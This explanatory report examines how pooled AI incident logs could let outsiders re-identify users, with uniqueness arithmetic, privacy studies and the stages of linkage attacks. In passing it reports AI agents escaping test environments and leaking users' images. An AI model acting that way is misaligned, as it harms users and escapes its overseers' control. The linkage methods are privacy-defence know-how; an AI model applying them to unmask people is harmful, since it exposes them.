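# Re-identification risk in shared AI safety incident logs

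## What is in a shared safety incident log, and who shares one?

Companies that run large AI models keep records of misuse and of safeguards being triggered, known as incident telemetry or incident logs. Software writes one row per event, giving the time, risk category, severity, product, action the company took and account involved. Each company sees only its own rows, so a fraud ring that splits its work among three companies' models can look like a minor nuisance to each of them. A new method of abuse can also spread from one company's model to another's before the second company knows about it. A pooled log could show both patterns.

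The rows describe people. Deleting their names before sharing the log helps, but the remaining details may be enough to work out who they are. Re-identification means correctly attaching a real identity to a record that its holder released without one.

"Incident" has no settled definition. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use the word for events that caused real-world harm and for near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. That covers both a user who asks for help with a phishing email and an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) that breaks out of a test environment. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases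 in which the models themselves misbehaved. Misuse by users raises the sharper privacy problem, because each incident amounts to an accusation against an account holder. But misbehavior by models can also involve users, as when OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users (Mills, 2026).

### How an event becomes a row

Most misuse rows begin with a classifier, a program that scores a message or a model's reply for signs of a particular risk, such as fraud or malware. When the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the reply, sends the exchange to a human reviewer or only makes a note. The reviewer may warn, suspend or ban the account, and the outcome goes into the log. Other rows begin with an investigator who follows a tip and works back through an account's history.

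The closest public view of this work is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written by three Anthropic employees. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and investigations. Anthropic summarised each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques from the summary, matched them to MITRE ATT&CK (a public catalogue of attackers' methods) and gave the account holder a risk score from 0 to 100. This produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account. The score drew on everything the account holder had done in the Claude chat app, in the coding tool Claude Code and through the API, which lets other software call the model.

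Guru and colleagues say that they anonymised the data so that nobody can identify the actors. However, they chose the 832 accounts from a larger number that Anthropic had banned, because Anthropic had enough detail on them to map their techniques. This makes anonymity harder to achieve, since detailed records are easier to recognise as well as more useful to share. One of the 832 is the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic had publicised in November 2025. It has the maximum score of 100, with 30 techniques across 13 of the catalogue's 14 tactics. Anyone who had read about the campaign could probably find its record in a version of the data without names, although the match would lead to a campaign and not to a person's name.

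### An example pool

No real pool is open to inspection, so this example is invented and uses round numbers. Three developers, Labs A, B and C, merge 90 days of logs. The pool holds 1,000,000 events from 400,000 accounts in 50 countries, an average of 2.5 events per account and roughly 11,000 events a day. Each event belongs to one of 20 risk categories. Fraud accounts for 300,000 events and biological misuse for 40.

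Before merging, each lab deletes names, email addresses and the text of conversations. It also swaps every account number for a random-looking code and uses the same code in all of that account's rows. The labs choose their codes separately, so a person with accounts at two labs appears as two strangers. Three rows might look like this:

| Time (UTC) | Lab | Account | Country | Risk category | Severity (1–5) | Product | Action taken |
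|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 08:14:07 | A | A-7f3c91 | Brazil | Fraud | 2 | Chat app | Reply blocked |
| 2 March, 08:16:52 | A | A-7f3c91 | Brazil | Fraud | 3 | Chat app | Account suspended |
| 19 March, 23:41:30 | C | C-e20b58 | Iceland | Biological misuse | 4 | API | Sent to human review |

The email addresses that the labs deleted were direct identifiers, fields that identify a person or an account on their own. The code A-7f3c91 is a pseudonym, which replaces an identifier and stays the same across one account's records. Analysts want pseudonyms because they need to tell one persistent offender from a hundred people who each tripped a filter once. But anyone who links a name to the first row of the table has also linked it to the second, and to every other row with that code.

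Time, country, product and risk category are quasi-identifiers, which don't identify anyone alone but can in combination. About a single field, little can be inferred when 300,000 events are labeled "fraud" and presumably thousands are labeled "Brazil". The third row, from Iceland, is easier to single out. Three labs and 50 countries make 150 combinations, and the log has only 40 biological events, so this row may well be Lab C's only biological event from Iceland.

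Even though the row is unique, an attacker needs auxiliary data, meaning knowledge from outside the released log, to link it to a person. Suppose a colleague knows that a biologist in Reykjavik was using Lab C's API late on 19 March and complained the next morning that the company was reviewing the account. The colleague can match the biologist to the row and learn that Lab C rated the request 4 out of 5 for severity. If the row actually belongs to another Icelandic biologist, the colleague has not re-identified anyone, but the first biologist still comes under suspicion.

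### Who can be exposed

People who deliberately misused a model have the most reason to fear being named in a shared log. Few readers will have much sympathy for them, and sharing information about them is largely the purpose of sharing logs. But each entry records a company's judgement, which no court has tested.

Users whom a safeguard flagged by mistake are a bigger worry, and there may be many of them. Suppose, hypothetically, that a classifier reads ten million messages, of which 1,000 are abusive. If it catches 90 per cent of the abusive messages and wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent ones, it raises 900 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. False flags tend to outnumber correct ones whenever a filter looks for something rare. Human review clears some of them, but a log with one row per event can still hold a row for each. Other cases are less clear-cut. Guru and colleagues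 give the hypothetical example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that could spread by itself. They treat the user's intent as effectively zero, but they designed their score to register the case anyway because the model still gave real help towards an attack. That is a sensible choice for defenders, but it means that a high score doesn't prove bad intent, and a recipient who sees only the score cannot tell whether the user meant harm.

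Customer organisations can also appear in the log. A business that builds a service on a developer's API may run thousands of its own users through one account, so a single row can embarrass both the business and whoever typed the message. The business may also be a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a public report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who stole a company's API keys during a break-in and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A log organised by account would attribute those attacks to the company whose key was stolen.

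Some of the people in these records never used the model. The cases in Anthropic's report include surveillance systems that operators built to identify and monitor dissidents, and an espionage group that targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials. The conversations behind such cases can contain the targets' names and contact details. Removing the account holder's identity doesn't protect the targets, because their details may remain in any summary or prompt shared with the log entry.

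Employees who report a failure inside their own company face a different risk because their colleagues may be able to identify them. Wei and Heim compare reporting systems by who learns the reporter's identity: it can be open, confidential (the recipient knows it but keeps it private) or anonymous. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, dispatchers and flight attendants. In an AI lab, a report on a fault in one internal system might come from a team of five, all of whom would know who was on shift.

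Finally, a log exposes the lab, because a column showing which company each event came from invites comparisons of who has the most fraud or the slowest response. These comparisons would be misleading, since a lab with better detection records more events, but a newspaper or regulator might make them anyway. Labs therefore have their own reasons for wanting anonymity, and proposals to "anonymise" incident data are not always meant to protect users. For example, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests letting companies anonymise and aggregate their reports to government to avoid punishing those that go looking for problems.

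### What companies share today

The main working channel between rival developers belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the industry supports. Its members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), sharing began as a pilot among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and anything they share must fall into one of three categories:

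- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards);
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them, including information about potential threat actors;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or offensive hacking.

The list does not include bulk misuse logs. Ordinary fraud, the largest category in the example pool, does not clearly fit under any of the three headings, because the agreement covers only severe risks distinctive to frontier models. The second heading comes closest to personal data. The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information, but it permits profiling threat actors for safety and security purposes, so members can share information about particular suspected attackers within the rules.

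The information they have actually shared looks more technical. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, mentions security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In April the companies' cooperation turned towards user behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to help detect adversarial distillation, which is training a competing model on their models' outputs without permission, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Distillation takes many queries, so comparing account activity across companies would be a natural way to detect it, but it is not publicly known whether the companies do this.

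The Forum's executive director, Meserole, does not seem to want bulk pooling. He told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that sharing channels should favour meaningful, actionable information over volume (*The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole 2026). He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law.

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous and usually runs in several directions among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it. A pooled log would be information sharing. The Forum expects many near misses, false positives and other weak signals to fall below the threshold for formal reports,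 and it considers voluntary channels better for analysing them. For privacy, this means that records about people who did nothing wrong would collect in the channel with the fewest legal requirements. The Forum also warns that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive harm or lawsuits.

Formal reports contain little that could identify a user. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena complain that these laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, and set such a high threshold for reporting that most incidents will go unreported.

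Several newer proposals would expand sharing. On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an Nvidia-backed group of more than 120 organisations, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes draft principles that include confidential reporting of security incidents and near misses, structured reviews that run from the model to its human operators, and governance that no single vendor controls. The details were still under discussion, as the group had issued an open request for proposals. Under the draft, organisations would submit accounts of what went wrong for others to learn from, rather than merge millions of rows of data. A detailed account of one failure can still identify the organisation that suffered it, and perhaps the engineer involved.

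*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes something closer to an intelligence agency, an AI Threat Fusion Center where cleared staff from government and the companies would combine classified intelligence with what the labs see, starting with biological threats. The article is unusually explicit about personal data. Companies would share suspicious actor patterns and high-risk prompts and outputs, but "not identifiable user logs". To ease antitrust worries, the center would combine anonymised data internally, so that the companies would not exchange it with each other. In practice, it is hard to keep identifying details out of the data that companies would share. A high-risk prompt may contain the user's employer or the name of a victim, and a pattern of activity made the Icelandic row in the example pool easy to recognise.

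Companies also publish misuse reports, like Anthropic's, which are selected cases rather than logs. Some include details such as the operators' online handles, which an attacker could use as auxiliary data. Anthropic says it also passes intelligence to authorities and industry partners where appropriate, and some results from the 832-account study went into Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Volunteers and non-profits run public databases such as the AI Incident Database, which collect alleged incidents from public submissions. Wei and Heim note that these often lack the information needed to learn from an incident.

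As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any labs pool record-level logs, meaning rows for individual events or accounts. The known exchanges cover jailbreaks, vulnerabilities and threat intelligence. Labs could be exchanging account data privately, since the Forum's channel is confidential and its second category could include such data.

The latest commitments don't change this. Six companies that signed a White House accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed in December to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, with minimum internal standards for safety controls to follow by 31 January 2027. None of the deadlines listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, concerns pooling incident data. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also hope to launch a self-regulatory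 body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body's planned work includes rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language summary of the same reporting. Common reporting rules would make the companies' records easier to combine, whether or not anyone intends that.

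## How identifying are timestamps, risk categories and usage patterns?

In the example pool, a timestamp precise to the second is enough on its own to single out most events. One precise only to the hour leaves hundreds of candidates, but someone who knows two or three such hours for one account can usually narrow them to a single code. Most risk categories narrow the search very little, but rare ones narrow it a lot. The evidence comes mainly from phone, card and hospital records, since no comparable test on AI incident logs appears to be public.

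### What uniqueness measures

Uniqueness is the share of records, or of people, whose combination of values nobody else in the data has. Nuñez von Voigt, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining*, treat it as a simple count. Sort the records into groups with identical values, then:

uniqueness = (number of groups with exactly one record) ÷ (number of records)

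Suppose a hospital has three patients: a man of 26, a woman of 78 and a woman of 26. Sex alone singles out only the man, and age alone singles out only the 78-year-old, but sex and age together single out all three. Combining attributes also singles out people in a whole country. Latanya Sweeney found that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87 per cent of the US population, a result cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026).

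Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues distinguish sample uniqueness, which counts records that are unique in the published data, from population uniqueness, which counts those that are also unique among everybody the data could have covered. A publisher can measure sample uniqueness directly but usually has to estimate population uniqueness with a statistical model. In a log of 43,809 applications for EU farm payments, the amount paid was unique for 41 per cent of cases in the sample and an estimated 16 per cent in the population. These estimates are rough. With five attributes, the sample figure was 84.5 per cent and the population estimate was 97 per cent, which is impossible if both are shares of the same records.

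For a safety log, the right population depends on what the attacker already knows. The Reykjavik biologist's colleague knew that Lab C was reviewing the account. Only people whom Lab C had flagged were candidates, so if Lab C contributed all its events, the log was the whole population and a unique row was enough to identify the biologist. If the colleague had known only that the biologist used the API that evening, the candidates would have included everyone in Iceland who did the same, perhaps 200 people, nearly all of them absent from the log. The row would still have been unique in the log, but it would have been much weaker evidence about the biologist. Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues assume the better-informed attacker, who knows that the target is in the log.

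Identifiability also depends on auxiliary data, and uniqueness measures how little of it an attacker would need. Even if every row in a log is unique, nobody may ever put a name to one, but the log offers no protection once somebody has the right outside fact.

### Timestamps

The example pool has 1,000,000 events in 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, which is 0.129 events per second. Assume for now that events fall evenly over the period and independently of each other. The chance that a given event shares its second with no other is then e^(−0.129), or 88 per cent. The same arithmetic works for coarser times and for added fields, if labs and countries also split the events evenly:

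| What the attacker knows about one event | Other events that fit, on average | Chance that the event is alone |
|---|---|---|
| The second | 0.13 | 88% |
| The minute | 7.7 | under 0.1% |
| The hour | 463 | practically nil |
| The minute, the lab and the country | 0.05 | 95% |
| The hour, the lab and the country | 3.1 | 5% |
| The hour, the lab and the country, and that it was fraud | 0.9 | 40% |

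Few people other than the user know to the second when a safeguard fired. Anyone who can read the user's screen or inbox may know, since a suspension notice carries a time. A business that calls a model through the API can log the time of every request, so its system administrators could match their records to the incident log almost one for one. A friend or colleague is more likely to remember that something happened "around three". Someone who sees a phone call or card payment can infer that a record exists, but seeing someone use a chat app doesn't reveal whether a filter fired.

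What makes hours dangerous is the pseudonym, because it lets an attacker demand that the same account fit several times at once. With 400,000 accounts, 2.5 events per account and 2,160 hours in the period, the expected number of accounts that fit m known hours purely by chance is:

chance matches = 400,000 × (2.5 ÷ 2,160)^m

An attacker who knows one hour gets 463 chance matches on average. With two known hours the average falls to 0.54, and the target is the only account that fits in a little under 60 per cent of cases. With three it falls to 0.0006, so about one target in 1,600 would share all three hours with another account. If the labs share only dates, the attacker needs more data points, with an average of 309 chance matches from two known days, 8.6 from three and 0.24 from four.

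Real activity is less even than this because people sleep, and even a log that mixes countries has busy and quiet hours. If half the hours are three times as busy as the other half, the share of events alone in their second drops only from 88 to 85 per cent. Uneven activity matters more when times are recorded to the hour. An event in an hour with a quarter of the usual traffic shares that hour with 116 others, compared with 463 for the average event, so people who are active in quiet hours are easier to find.

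Events also come in bursts. The two Brazilian rows in the example pool are less than three minutes apart, because a user whose reply is blocked tends to try again. An attacker who knows about both events therefore knows only one distinct hour. Bursts also distort the count of unique rows. If a script trips a filter forty times in one second, it produces forty rows that are not unique by time, even though they all belong to one account, so measurements of risk in a real log should count accounts rather than rows.

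The spread of activity between accounts matters most. An average of 2.5 events could mean that 300,000 accounts have one event each and the other 100,000 have seven. The single-event accounts have no second event to match, so an attacker who knows the hour is left with hundreds of candidates unless another field narrows them down. For the seven-event accounts, two known hours leave an average of about one chance match, compared with half of one under an even spread, because heavy users are more likely to match each other. A third known hour reduces the average to 0.003.

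Timestamps can reveal a user's rough location even after a lab has deleted the country column. If an account has 30 rows and none fall between 03:00 and 11:00 UTC, its user probably sleeps on Brazilian time. That person could be in Brazil, Argentina or Uruguay, or could be working nights in Europe.

The even-spread figures are probably too high. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, built a statistical model of phone users' movements. The model overestimated uniqueness when they replaced the real daily rhythm with a flat one, and also when they replaced people's preference for a few favourite places with an even spread over all their places.

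### Usage patterns

The rows under one pseudonym form a trace, and researchers have measured how unique traces are in several kinds of log. They usually pick a person in the data, draw a few points at random from that person's trace, and count how many traces contain all of those points. If only one does, the person is unique given that many points.

*Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, made this test standard. It used fifteen months of mobile-phone records for 1.5 million people, in which each call or text left a point made up of the hour and the antenna that handled it. Four points were enough to single out 95 per cent of people. As the data get coarser, uniqueness falls roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. Halving the precision of the times, or of the places, multiplies uniqueness by 2^(−1/10), or 0.93. A tenfold loss multiplies it by 0.79,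 so a data set that started at 95 per cent unique would still be at about 75 per cent. This rule is an empirical fit to one operator's data, but it explains why rounding reduces uniqueness less than people expect if they assume a proportional effect.

Card payments are similar. *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) analysed three months of transactions by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The records gave the day and the shop, with no names or account numbers. Four known purchases singled out 90 per cent of people, and knowing the rough price raised the chance of singling someone out by 22 per cent on average. The researchers then made the data much coarser, placing each purchase only within a 15-day window and a group of 350 shops, with an approximate price. Four known purchases then singled out fewer than 15 per cent of people, but ten still singled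 out more than 80 per cent. The paper calls these people "reidentified", but the researchers only counted people whose known purchases matched no one else's, and did not attach names to them.

Exposure in the card data was also uneven. The odds of being singled out were about 1.2 times as high for women as for men, and about 1.7 times as high for people with high incomes as for those with low incomes. How people divided their time among shops best distinguished the groups. By analogy, the most distinctive traces in an incident log would belong to users who trip several different safeguards in several products, such as security researchers and people who test models for a living. Many of these users are doing nothing wrong.

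A person who is unique among a million people may have many matches among twenty million, so these results may overstate the risk in a large pooled log. The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam made this argument about the card study, and estimated that uniqueness would fall from 90 per cent in the sample to about 1 per cent in a population of 22 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested the argument on three months of phone records for a million people. With three known points per person, uniqueness fell from 98 per cent among 100,000 people to 93 per cent among a million. With two points, it was 69 per cent among a million.

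Farzanehfar and colleagues then ran El Emam's method on their own data. Starting from 86 per cent uniqueness among 200,000 people with two points, it predicted 30 per cent for a million, when the real figure was about 70 per cent. The method underestimates because it assumes that every trace is either unique or has exactly one identical twin, which they proved always yields the lowest possible estimate. El Emam was right that uniqueness falls as the population grows, but it falls slowly. Their own model put it at 93 per cent for a country of 60 million with four points. That figure is an extrapolation, and the lower bound they could prove, assuming that people's traces are independent of each other, was only 22 per cent for four points, though it rose to 87 per cent for five. When they varied the model's inputs widely for a population of 20 million, uniqueness with four points averaged 88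 per cent and never fell below 43 per cent.

The number of points an attacker needs varies considerably between data sets. *YJMob100K* is a public data set of 100,000 phone users in an undisclosed Japanese metropolitan area. Its publishers put positions into 500-metre squares and times into half-hour slots, and hid the real dates. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) worked out the dates and found that one known point singled out about 13 per cent of users and two points singled out 97 per cent. In phone records from Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75 per cent of frequent callers, and that further points raised the figure only to about 80. In Shenzhen, 37 per cent of users called frequently, against 80 per cent in the United States, and people who rarely call leave few points to match.

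Most accounts in an incident log would look like those infrequent callers, and their data points are also less informative. Each point in a phone trace combines an hour with one of perhaps thousands of antennas, and the antenna changes as the person moves. In the example pool, the lab and the country stay the same in nearly every row of an account, so they help the attacker only on the first row. Each later row adds only its time, its category and a few details. The percentages from phone and card data therefore overstate the risk for the typical account in the pool, though they may be about right for the busiest ones.

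Of the data studied in published research, business event logs are the most similar to incident logs. In them, software records each step of a process with its time. Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues measured re-identification risk in twelve public event logs in which each case is a person. Their main example is a Dutch hospital's log of 1,049 patients with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It covers 16 kinds of step, such as registration, triage and antibiotics, and averages 14 steps per patient. The hospital had shifted the times before publishing the log, so the researchers tested what an attacker could do if the times were true, and found that four steps with their exact times were enough to single out every patient.

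The same test shows which columns did the damage:

| What remained in the sepsis log | Patients singled out |
|---|---|
| Steps with exact times, four known | 100% |
| Steps with times cut to the day, four known | 31% |
| Steps with times cut to the day, all known | 70% |
| Steps, departments and age group, no times | about 37% |
| Steps and age group only | at most 9% |

Time mattered most here, as it does in the example pool, but sequences of steps can identify people even without times. In another of the twelve logs, the fixed attributes of a case singled out only 1.1 per cent of people, while the steps and their details, without times, singled out 84.4 per cent. Uniqueness went above 62 per cent in eleven of the twelve logs. The exception, which had no unique cases, recorded times only to the day and had very few kinds of step. If its times are coarse, an incident log with 20 risk categories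 and about five possible actions is closer to that exception than the hospital log is.

These logs are much smaller than a pooled safety log, and their traces are longer than 2.5 rows. Both differences make the hospital figures higher than a pool's would be. The researchers left a log of IT incidents out of their count because its cases were technical faults, not people, but they noted that a person had handled each incident and that someone could rearrange the log to follow those people. Likewise, a pooled safety log with a column for the reviewer, or even just the review team, would be a record of staff working hours.

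So far the attacker has known some of the exact events in the log, but an attacker can manage with less because people's habits persist. Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, used 35 weeks of call and text records for 43,606 people. They trained a neural network to turn one week of a person's behaviour into a list of numbers, called a profile, so that profiles of the same person would be close together and profiles of different people far apart. To attack the data, they took a profile from a week outside the supposedly anonymous period and looked for the nearest profile inside it, so the two profiles had no events in common.

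The attack picked the right person out of 43,606 in 52 per cent of cases when given a week of calls and texts from the target and the target's contacts, and the right person was among its top ten guesses in 77 per cent. With sixteen weeks of outside data, the 52 per cent rose to 66 per cent. After a gap of 20 weeks, the one-week attack still worked 24 per cent of the time. Accuracy dipped in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests that the network had learned people's weekly routines. *Expanding the attack surface*, a study of location records, found a similarly slow decline, with identification accuracy dropping by 0.93 percentage points for each week added to the gap.

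Incident logs record no contacts between users, so the most relevant result from Creţu and colleagues is a less quoted one. When their attack had only the target's own calls and texts, without the contacts' activity, accuracy fell to 15 per cent, and to 6 per cent after 20 weeks. Those figures are still thousands of times better than guessing, but an attacker who is wrong 85 per cent of the time has only a lead. Other things being equal, people with more interactions were easier to find, which matches the card and phone data and again suggests that heavy users are at greater risk.

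Persistent habits also weaken the protection that separate codes give a person with accounts at two labs. Creţu and colleagues showed that people can remain linkable when a data holder changes every pseudonym, because their behaviour under the new code resembles their behaviour under the old one. Web browsing gives a rough idea of how much behaviour this takes. *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* compared fingerprints from successive stretches of the same person's browsing. Two hours of data gave a match in 65 per cent of cases and four hours gave 76 per cent. After six hours, each further hour added only about two percentage points. A couple of flagged prompts contain far less behaviour than that, but an account that a criminal group uses daily might contain as much.

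### Risk categories and small cells

A common risk category such as fraud hardly identifies anybody on its own, but the 40 biological events would come from only 16 accounts if each account had the average of 2.5 events.

The Icelandic row is probably the only one with its combination of lab and country, and the same is probably true of most of the other biological rows. If each of the 40 events is equally likely to fall in any of the 150 combinations of lab and country, each has a 77 per cent chance of being the only one in its combination, even without the timestamp.

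Tables of counts have the same weakness, even though they don't list individual events. A cell is one combination of values, for example "biological misuse, Lab C, week 3". Thirteen weeks and three labs make 39 cells for the 40 biological events. If each event were equally likely to fall in any cell, about 14 cells would contain exactly one event. If the example cell contains a 1, a reader who knows that Lab C reviewed the biologist's account in week 3 knows that the event is the biologist's. If the table also gives the average severity for each cell, the reader learns the biologist's severity score.

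The category column also creates a risk that uniqueness doesn't measure. Appearing in an incident log reveals more about someone than appearing in a phone company's data, because it shows that a safeguard fired on their account, and the category shows roughly why. An attacker who can prove that one of five rows belongs to a neighbour, without knowing which, has still learned that an AI company flagged the neighbour.

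Common categories can be the most sensitive. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company then reported roughly 800 million weekly users, so the first figure is about 1.2 million people. In a group that size, the category alone would not single anyone out. But if a pool included self-harm among its categories, the category column would amount to a health record for everyone it covered, and if an account was flagged for self-harm in one row and fraud in another, the pool would link both flags to the same account.

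A category is also a classifier's prediction, and the rarer the risk, the more often a flag is wrong. In the earlier example of ten million messages, about one flag in 12 was correct. Suppose instead that one account in 100,000 is trying to misuse biology, and that a very good classifier catches 99 per cent of such accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 accounts, it would flag about 100 innocent ones and, almost certainly, the one real case, so about one flagged account in 100 would be a true case.

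For a risk as common as OpenAI's 0.15 per cent, about 60 in 100 of the same classifier's flags would be correct. So the rarest categories, where a person is easiest to single out, are also those where a flag is least likely to be correct. If someone correctly names the person behind an unreviewed row in the biological category, the flag will still be false 99 times in 100.

Labs can improve these odds before they share anything. If reviewers clear 95 per cent of the false flags and keep every genuine one, the share of true cases rises from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent. Two flags on the same account would mean a 91 per cent chance of a true case if their errors were independent, but they rarely would be. A virologist who sets off a false alarm by asking about viral proteins on Monday is likely to ask about them again on Thursday. Repeat flags therefore partly reflect a person's job, and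 a longer trace makes that person easier to recognise. The example pool has only 40 biological events, so it must represent what remains after reviewers or a much stricter threshold have removed nearly all the false alarms. Even then, a reader can't tell from a row whether it is one of the remaining false alarms.

### Weak fields in combination

A log's remaining columns, such as severity, product and action taken, have only a few values each, but they can quickly become identifying when combined, as an experiment on computer files shows. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a cloud-hosted model plan work on a user's files while their names, paths and text stay on the user's machine. The system replaces each file with a short description made up of fixed labels for its type, its role (such as "payment service"), the sorts of things it contains and how sensitive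 it is.

To see what the labels gave away, the researchers played an attacker who knows a file's real properties and has to pick it out of a group of candidates by its labels:

| Labels that the attacker uses | Right answers, 15 files | Right answers, 30 files |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Type | 33.5% | 19.7% |
| Type and role | 78.6% | 63.3% |
| Type, role, contents and sensitivity | 94.1% | over 88% |

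Doubling the group hurt the attacker who knew only the type far more than it hurt the one with all four labels. Yu and colleagues responded by limiting how much the system can release about each file. They decided by judgement how much each label counts toward the limit, and made links between files count most because they considered relationships the most identifying. In an incident log, the closest equivalent to such a link is the pseudonym that connects an account's rows.

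These were files from a library of templates, in groups of at most 30, and the attacker had perfect knowledge of the target, so the percentages can't be applied to 400,000 accounts. The multiplication behind them does apply to the example pool. If the log distinguishes three products, four actions, 20 categories and five severity levels, there are 1,200 possible combinations. Adding lab and country makes 180,000, and adding the day makes 16 million, for one million events. If events fell evenly across these combinations, 94 per cent would be the only event in their combination.

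Events wouldn't fall evenly across the possible combinations of fields, and this makes a large difference for ordinary rows. The first row of the example pool is a blocked reply to a Brazilian user suspected of fraud in Lab A's chat app, with severity 2. Suppose that Brazil produces 5 per cent of events, that 30 per cent of its fraud events have severity 2, that 60 per cent of those happen in the chat app and that 60 per cent of those lead to a blocked reply. About six rows a day would then look exactly like this one. An attacker who knew the day and every other field would still have about six candidates, and also knowing the hour would narrow them to one about 78 per cent of the time.

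The Icelandic biologist's row is unique even without the day, hour, severity or product. An average over the whole pool would hide this, since fraud makes up 30 per cent of the events and biological misuse 0.004 per cent. To find out whom its log exposes, a lab would have to calculate uniqueness separately for each category and country, and separately for accounts with one row and accounts with many.

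## How does a linkage attack on a pooled log work?

To put a name to a row, an attacker has to find the same events recorded somewhere else, next to a name. Privacy researchers call this a linkage attack, and it usually has five steps:

1. Choose a person to look for in the log, or a row that seems worth explaining.
2. Collect outside facts about that person, or about everyone who might be behind the row.
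3. Score each candidate by how well it fits the facts.
4. Check whether the best candidate fits much better than the second best.
5. If it does, name the match. If it doesn't, find more facts or give up.

### Starting from a person or from a record

The best-known linkage attack targeted one person, Massachusetts governor William Weld. In the 1990s an agency that insured state employees gave researchers their hospital records without names or addresses, and Weld assured the public that this protected patients. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, knew that Weld lived in Cambridge and bought the city's voter roll for 20 dollars. It listed names with birth dates, sexes and zip codes, and the hospital data contained the same three fields. Six people in Cambridge had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only Weld among them lived in his zip code. Sweeney found his record and sent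 it to his office, including his diagnoses and prescriptions. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) quotes this account, by the law professor Paul Ohm, in order to dispute it.

A linkage attack can use fields that aren't demographic. In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, Sweeney says that any unique combination of values works if it appears both in a data set with names and in one without. In an incident log, a few timestamps could form such a combination.

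A Canadian broadcaster worked the other way, from a record to a person. It used an access-to-information request to obtain Health Canada's database of suspected drug reactions, which is in effect an incident log for medicines. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* (El Emam, Dankar and colleagues, 2013) describes how the broadcaster matched one record, of a 26-year-old woman who had died while taking a drug, with published obituaries, then contacted her family and aired the story.

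El Emam and colleagues then simulated the same attack on the other deaths in the database. A record of a 44-year-old man who died in Ontario on a given day might match four obituaries. Picking one at random would be right a quarter of the time, but a journalist can phone all four families. The risk from an attacker who makes only one call was high when the database gave the province, age, sex and exact report date, and low when it gave only the month and year of the report. The risk from an attacker who calls every family on the list was high for all records, though the researchers doubted that many people would go to the expense. An incident log that leaves three or four candidates per row therefore gives little protection against someone willing to contact them all.

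Reporters needed hardly any outside data to identify a person in AOL's search logs. In 2006 the company published three months of searches by roughly 658,000 people, according to Schneier on Security's *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, with a number in place of each user name. Battelle Media's *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher* (2006) quotes the New York Times on how its reporters traced user 4417749, who had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular subdivision and several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. Thousands of people could have made any one of those searches, but the number showed that they all came from the same user. An incident log that keeps prompts or reviewers' notes under an account code has the same weakness.

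### Scoring candidates when the facts are vague

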